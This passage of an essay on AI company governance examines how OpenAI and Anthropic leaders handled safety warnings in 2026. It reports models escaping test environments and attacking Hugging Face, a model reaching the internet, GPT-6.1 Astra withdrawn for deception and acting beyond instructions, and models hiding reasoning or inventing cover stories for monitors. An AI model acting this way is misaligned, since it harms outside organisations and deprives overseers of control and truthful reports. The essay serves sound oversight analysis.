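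OpenAI has a second document, written to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. In OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, the company undertakes not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels. Somebody still has to judge what is acceptable. OpenAI writes down its justification, drawing on the Safety Advisory Group and, where "available and appropriate", on outside experts. In November 2026 it brought outsiders closer, naming Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as its first embedded assessors. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes protocols for settling disputes, disclosing conflicts of interest and publishing results. (It had also added new internal reviews after pausing some training earlier in the year.)

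At Anthropic, staff experts draft a Risk Report every three to six months, and colleagues criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, then make what Anthropic calls the "ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is adequate and on any plans that depend on it. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body with a formal role in the company's governance, hear about the decision afterwards. Their approval is required only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other developers already impose much the same risk.

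That exception involves the board when the company's strategy is most obviously in question. If Anthropic thinks the risk from the whole industry is high and uses competition to justify going ahead, it has to compare itself with its rivals and explain the benefits of continuing. But company staff write that analysis, and no independent red team has to attack it before the vote.

Outside review is compulsory only if a model can automate AI research to a degree defined in the policy and Anthropic has removed so much from the public report that readers can't judge its conclusions. The Trust can also demand a review, and it must approve the reviewer. Reviewers may have no financial interest in Anthropic and can publish criticism of the company. They normally get the report within a week of the board receiving it and have 30 days to comment, but by then the executives have already made their decision.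 Anthropic says it will try to have reviews finished before the board considers a report.

The policy is stronger on protecting people who raise concerns. At least 200 employees see the full report, so many people could challenge a misleading public version. Staff can report a breach anonymously, and they can go to an executive who does not answer to the Responsible Scaling Officer, which matters because that officer also approves releases. At least one board member must receive any complaint about the officer. Anthropic promises to protect people who report breaches from retaliation and sends the board a quarterly summary of their reports. Once a year an outside firm checks whether the company has followed its procedures, but not whether its decisions were sound.

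Anthropic also has to explain in each report why it thinks the benefits justify the risks. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by an AI governance research group, notes that the company can use these reports to warn that risk across the industry is unacceptably high even while it proceeds. The reports would at least give critics reasons to examine, which Joint Forces Command never gave Van Riper.

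In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind assigned committees such as its AGI Safety Council to review and approve the response when a model reached an alert threshold. The company did not name an individual who could stop a release.

At both OpenAI and Anthropic, the executives who normally decide whether to release a model are also responsible for the company's commercial success. A chief executive deciding whether to delay a model is in a position similar to Kernan's, with a schedule to keep and a programme to defend. The formal check on executives is stronger at OpenAI, where the board committee can halt a release, than at Anthropic, where directors normally learn of a decision after executives have made it. Anthropic's directors could still intervene, but the normal procedure does not require them to consider the question beforehand.

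### Whether law can replace a willing boss

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes the law's approach as trusting companies to design their own risk practices and disclose the evidence, while government bodies check their claims. The state's attorney general can seek penalties from a large developer that breaks its framework.

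SB 53 also gives legal protection to employees who report bad news, if their job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. A large developer must give them an anonymous reporting channel, update them monthly on their report, and pass reports on to its directors each quarter. Bogdan Dzakovic, whose memo to the head of the aviation authority went unanswered, would have benefited from such a rule. But the protection is for employees, so it would not have helped the two outside testers whose bosses wanted the blue team to win.

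Other states are adding deadlines and audits. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and applies to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) reports that these developers will have to disclose critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, and will face fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois will be the first state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

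The White House has moved faster, but its measures are voluntary. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month after that deadline. These commitments are meant to overcome company leaders' reluctance, but they depend on those same leaders to carry them out.

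These measures can replace part of what a sponsor does. A legal duty to hire an auditor secures a budget for outside scrutiny even if the chief executive finds it irritating, and whistleblower protection limits how an angry manager can retaliate. Making executives take an interest in the results is much harder to do by law. The Chinese interviews show what can happen when a company tests mainly to satisfy the authorities. One participant tested whether a government chatbot would repeat any of four or five thousand sensitive terms, which government agencies and internet monitoring firms had compiled. Another checked a social media company's chatbot against assigned keywords, and his team discussed nothing beyond the list. Neither man was asked to look for dangers that weren't already listed.

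American law leaves companies more room to decide what to test, which avoids this problem but gives an unwilling boss more discretion. OpenAI's legal framework, for example, sets out risk categories and commits the company to a yearly assessment and to publishing material changes within 30 days. The law requires OpenAI to explain its process but doesn't specify who makes the final decision on a release. For those details, OpenAI refers readers to its Preparedness Framework.

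Audits could narrow that discretion if the auditors are independent and have the authority to look beyond paperwork. An auditor can easily check whether a company ran the tests it promised and whether the right people signed the report. Judging whether the tests were demanding enough takes technical skill and access. An auditor whom the company chooses and pays also has a reason to please it, like the contractors in China. OpenAI has backed a California bill on standards for AI auditors and another on independent safety assessments, so at least one developer accepts in principle that companies should not set all of these terms themselves.

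The state laws and the White House commitments mainly cover dangerous models and the controls around them. A board that wants someone to challenge the decision to build the next model still has to ask for that itself.

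## How AI company leaders responded to warnings in 2026

### Two e-mails before a break-in

Some months before July 2026, two OpenAI employees e-mailed top executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives answered that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could be released on time, according to The New York Times, whose reporters saw the messages (*OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security*, 2026). The employees said that the company added no security measures afterwards, according to Business Standard's reprint of the article (2026). In July, OpenAI's models broke out of their test environments and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and other organisations.

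The Times does not describe the two employees as a red team, so the case is relevant to Zenko's rule only by analogy. A leader who commissions a red team has asked for criticism, and these executives apparently had not. But the executives received bad news and had the power to act on it, so their response can be judged the way a leader's response to a red team would be.

Unlike Bogdan Dzakovic, who got no answer from the head of the aviation authority, the employees got an answer from the executives, but it was about the release date. If the executives had weighed the warning, they could have explained why the existing monitoring was good enough, or offered a smaller measure that fitted the schedule. They may have done so in messages that the Times did not see. OpenAI told the Times that it is committed to safety and acts promptly on reported problems, according to an automated summary in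 The Straits Times.

OpenAI's later statements fit the warning. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, OpenAI explained that its monitoring had concentrated on the work it considered riskiest and had not covered every run in which models used tools. Two weeks later, in *Path to Astra* (2026), it added that the safeguards on its public products would probably have prevented the Hugging Face incident. So the company already had protections that it wasn't using in its tests. It couldn't have switched them all on, because some make a model refuse hacking requests, which would spoil a test of hacking ability, but monitoring doesn't have that drawback.

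The executives may look worse in hindsight than they deserve. Staff at a large company raise many worries, and the two e-mails became news because of what happened next. But the Times has some evidence of a wider pattern. Independent security researchers told the paper they had found flaws exposing employees' internal communications, and that OpenAI initially disregarded their reports.

### Two pauses and a cancelled launch

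After the break-in, OpenAI immediately stopped its research models from running any job that could execute code or use tools with internet access, then decided case by case which jobs could safely resume. On 7 August it announced that it could not rule out "critical" hacking capabilities in an unreleased model called Astra. It told Axios that it would slow Astra's development until the right safeguards were in place, as its safety framework required (Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026)). For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and error with rewards) on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned training run of this kind stayed on hold until 28 August.

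OpenAI said in its August statement that the new monitoring takes about 20 per cent as much computing power as the work it monitors. AI companies compete for computing power, so using it for monitoring is a form of sponsorship that is hard to fake. The company also set a deadline for responding to the most serious alarms, which the aviation authority never did for its red team's findings. Staff are expected to pause the work if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that such an alarm is false.

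These measures did not prevent the kind of problem the two employees had worried about. On 20 September, a research model gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped that training run, then paused all training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it had closed the gap and done more red teaming on the system, according to the company's account in IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). The pause lasted until 1 October. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) attributes it to the failure of upgrades that OpenAI had made after the Hugging Face attack. The network barriers failed, but the company's monitors did catch the model this time.

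During this pause, on 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model was too deceptive and went beyond its instructions without checking back, according to Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. Of all the episodes at OpenAI that year, this comes closest to what Zenko wants from a boss, because the company gave up the launch of a nearly finished product after its own testers found these serious faults.

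Cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra probably hurt OpenAI less than it sounds. Customers already had a new model, because OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra at the beginning of September and two smaller models later that month (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). A successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in mid-November. OpenAI confirmed the cancellation only after *The Wall Street Journal* had reported it, so outsiders can't tell whether the company would have explained its reasons unprompted.

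Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credits OpenAI for the decision but objects that a private company should not be the one to make it. The objection also applies to Zenko's rule, because a safeguard that depends on the boss's attitude can disappear when the boss is replaced or changes their mind.

OpenAI has since turned some of these decisions into rules. In late September it published guidelines for safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says that developers should have to document safety before continuing any reinforcement learning run on the most advanced models, but it calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star". The September incident shows why OpenAI was cautious. Its safety case for that run depended on the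 assumption that the model could not reach the live internet.

Under rules OpenAI published on 18 November, a model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before employees can use it and again before the public can. Teams of OpenAI's own models continually try to break out of the research environment, in effect serving as a permanent automated red team. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that employees can flag safety incidents for possible public disclosure and that disagreements go to the Safety Advisory Group. Employees with a worry like the one in the e-mails would now have more places to take it. But the advisory group consists of company leaders, so an employee who disagrees with management would be appealing to other managers.

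### Three dismissals

Around the beginning of October, within days of cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI fired three employees who worked on safety: Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. According to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), they allege that the company punished them for being outspoken about safety or for working with outside researchers. OpenAI denies this and says they broke clear policies on handling sensitive information more than once.

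Two of the three had helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI had allowed two outside organisations to examine its internal records of the incident: METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the risk of humans losing control of AI, and Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. Korbak was their technical contact. He says OpenAI told him it was firing him for the way he communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. Balesni says that on his exit call the company complained that he talked too much to outside safety groups and implied that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies. Wang says the stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's e-mail. She says she had once needed access for her work and could not get the IT department to remove it.

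OpenAI shared an internal memo with NPR that reads, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." The company also said it agreed with the three employees' recommendations, including that it keep working with outside researchers.

Neither side has proved its case. An outsider would need to see the messages and the policies, and know how OpenAI treats other employees who break the same rules, to judge the dispute. Wang explained why she had access to the inbox, but not whether she was entitled to use it. OpenAI told NPR that the mishandling of information went beyond the employees' work with an outside evaluator, which implies that its complaint included this work. A company that invites evaluators in has to decide what staff may tell them, and unclear limits would have put Korbak most at risk because his role was to talk to METR.

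The dismissals may weaken protection at OpenAI even if all three were justified. The company may have good reasons not to discuss personnel matters in public. But colleagues who don't know what the three did wrong can't tell which conversations with an evaluator are safe, and the easiest way to avoid trouble is to say less. The three warned of this chilling effect in a letter to OpenAI's safety leadership.

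Balesni's fear that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to cut off METR has not come true so far. In November, OpenAI included METR among its first embedded assessors, under protocols with a section on discussions with employees.

### Anthropic's restricted model and METR's review

In April 2026, three months before the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic restricted the release of Claude Mythos Preview, citing a leap in the model's hacking ability. It gave the model only to selected organisations, which were to use it to secure their software in a programme called Project Glasswing. The research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026). It found that the model's ability to exploit software flaws had jumped to about seven months ahead of the trend, but that the practical gain in finding flaws was unclear.

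On 9 June, Anthropic released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, to the general public, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. The company had kept this level of capability from the public for about two months, during which it helped some possible victims of hacking prepare. Outsiders can see the decision but not who argued for it, so it is evidence of willingness to act but offers little evidence about protection. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that some Anthropic models also gained unauthorised access during tests, after they were mistakenly connected to the internet.

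Anthropic claimed that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. Misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. METR examined the claim in its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 20 October. Its best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause such harm, and less because of the company's safeguards and alignment training. This reassurance will therefore weaken as the models improve.

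METR called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, METR concluded that the company's monitoring was probably weaker than the published evidence suggested.

Anthropic gave METR, an outside reviewer, material that made the company look worse, and METR published its conclusion. Paul Van Riper had no comparable right to publish his report on Millennium Challenge. But METR agreed with Anthropic on the main question. A review that found high risk just before a major release would be a harder test of the company's tolerance for criticism. Letting a critic publish also doesn't commit the company to changing anything.

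### What employees told Axios

In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) cites more than two dozen sources who say that many employees at the two companies no longer believe their most powerful internal models can be released safely. Researchers told her that these models had become difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests, and that some had hidden their reasoning or invented a cover story for human monitors. Some insiders think these problems can be solved, while others want the companies to stop training new models. Several employees said that executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were, and people with direct knowledge feared that executives would put profits first.

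An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe" and that the company might hold back "even when it costs us". The spokesperson added that Anthropic had delayed an early stage of training for a recent model to allow for more security. Both replies concern what the companies do with their models, and they don't settle the employees' other complaint, that their leaders didn't grasp the danger.

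The sources are anonymous, but that doesn't prove they feared punishment, since ordinary confidentiality rules could explain it. "Many employees" could also mean a small share of the staff. Some criticism is clearly safe to voice, such as a worry the boss has already expressed. In September, Anthropic's head of alignment wrote publicly that development was becoming too fast to keep safe, quoting an essay by the chief executive, Dario Amodei. Calling for an end to training, by contrast, goes against the company's whole strategy.

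| Episode | Sponsorship | Protection | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| E-mails to OpenAI executives | None visible | Unknown | None reported before the break-in |
| OpenAI's August pause | Strong: staff time and computing power | Not tested | After harm to outsiders |
| OpenAI's September pause | Strong | Not tested | After a breach, before any known serious harm |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Strong: internal tests stopped a launch | Unknown | Before release |
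| OpenAI dismissals | Outside evaluators had access | Disputed | METR stayed on as an assessor |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Unclear who asked for the restriction | Not tested | Before wide release |
| METR's review of Anthropic | Good: access to unpublished examples | Good: METR published its criticism | Not yet clear |
| Staff fears reported by Axios | Unclear | Doubtful, on anonymous evidence | Both companies point to delays |

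### Commercial pressure or the leaders' attitude

The executives who answered the two e-mails gave the release schedule as their reason, so commercial pressure played a part. OpenAI makes a similar argument about the whole industry. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports that a post by Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and the company proposed shared limits on AI development, partly because a developer that holds back alone can fall behind its rivals. If that is right, even a chief executive who wants to hear bad news can act on only some of it without falling behind. The argument also suits a company that would like its competitors to slow down at the same time.

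OpenAI paused training twice and cancelled a launch after July, though its rivals were no weaker in September than in the spring, so competition cannot explain the change in its behavior. Ignoring warnings had become riskier. In July, after the break-in, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter calling for slower development, and in November California sued OpenAI over the escapes. Releasing a deceptive model in October could have harmed the company more than withholding it. A leader who had learned to value criticism would probably have made the same decision as one who was protecting the business, so it is impossible to tell from OpenAI's decisions that autumn which kind of leader it had.

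Decisions made before any public disaster are more useful for telling the two explanations apart. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview without one. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) reports that the company paused internal access to a model built for long tasks after employees' limited use of it revealed failures that the company's earlier tests had missed. OpenAI's leaders therefore acted on at least one warning, even around the time of the break-in.

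The type of evidence may partly explain the difference. In each case where leaders held back a model or stopped work, they were responding to a test result or an incident. The two employees could only argue that something might go wrong because nobody was watching closely enough. A mock break-in also produces a concrete result, which gives it an advantage over doubts about a strategy. METR's criticism of Anthropic was such a doubt. METR had not caught a model causing a catastrophe, but objected that the company might not notice if the risk rose.
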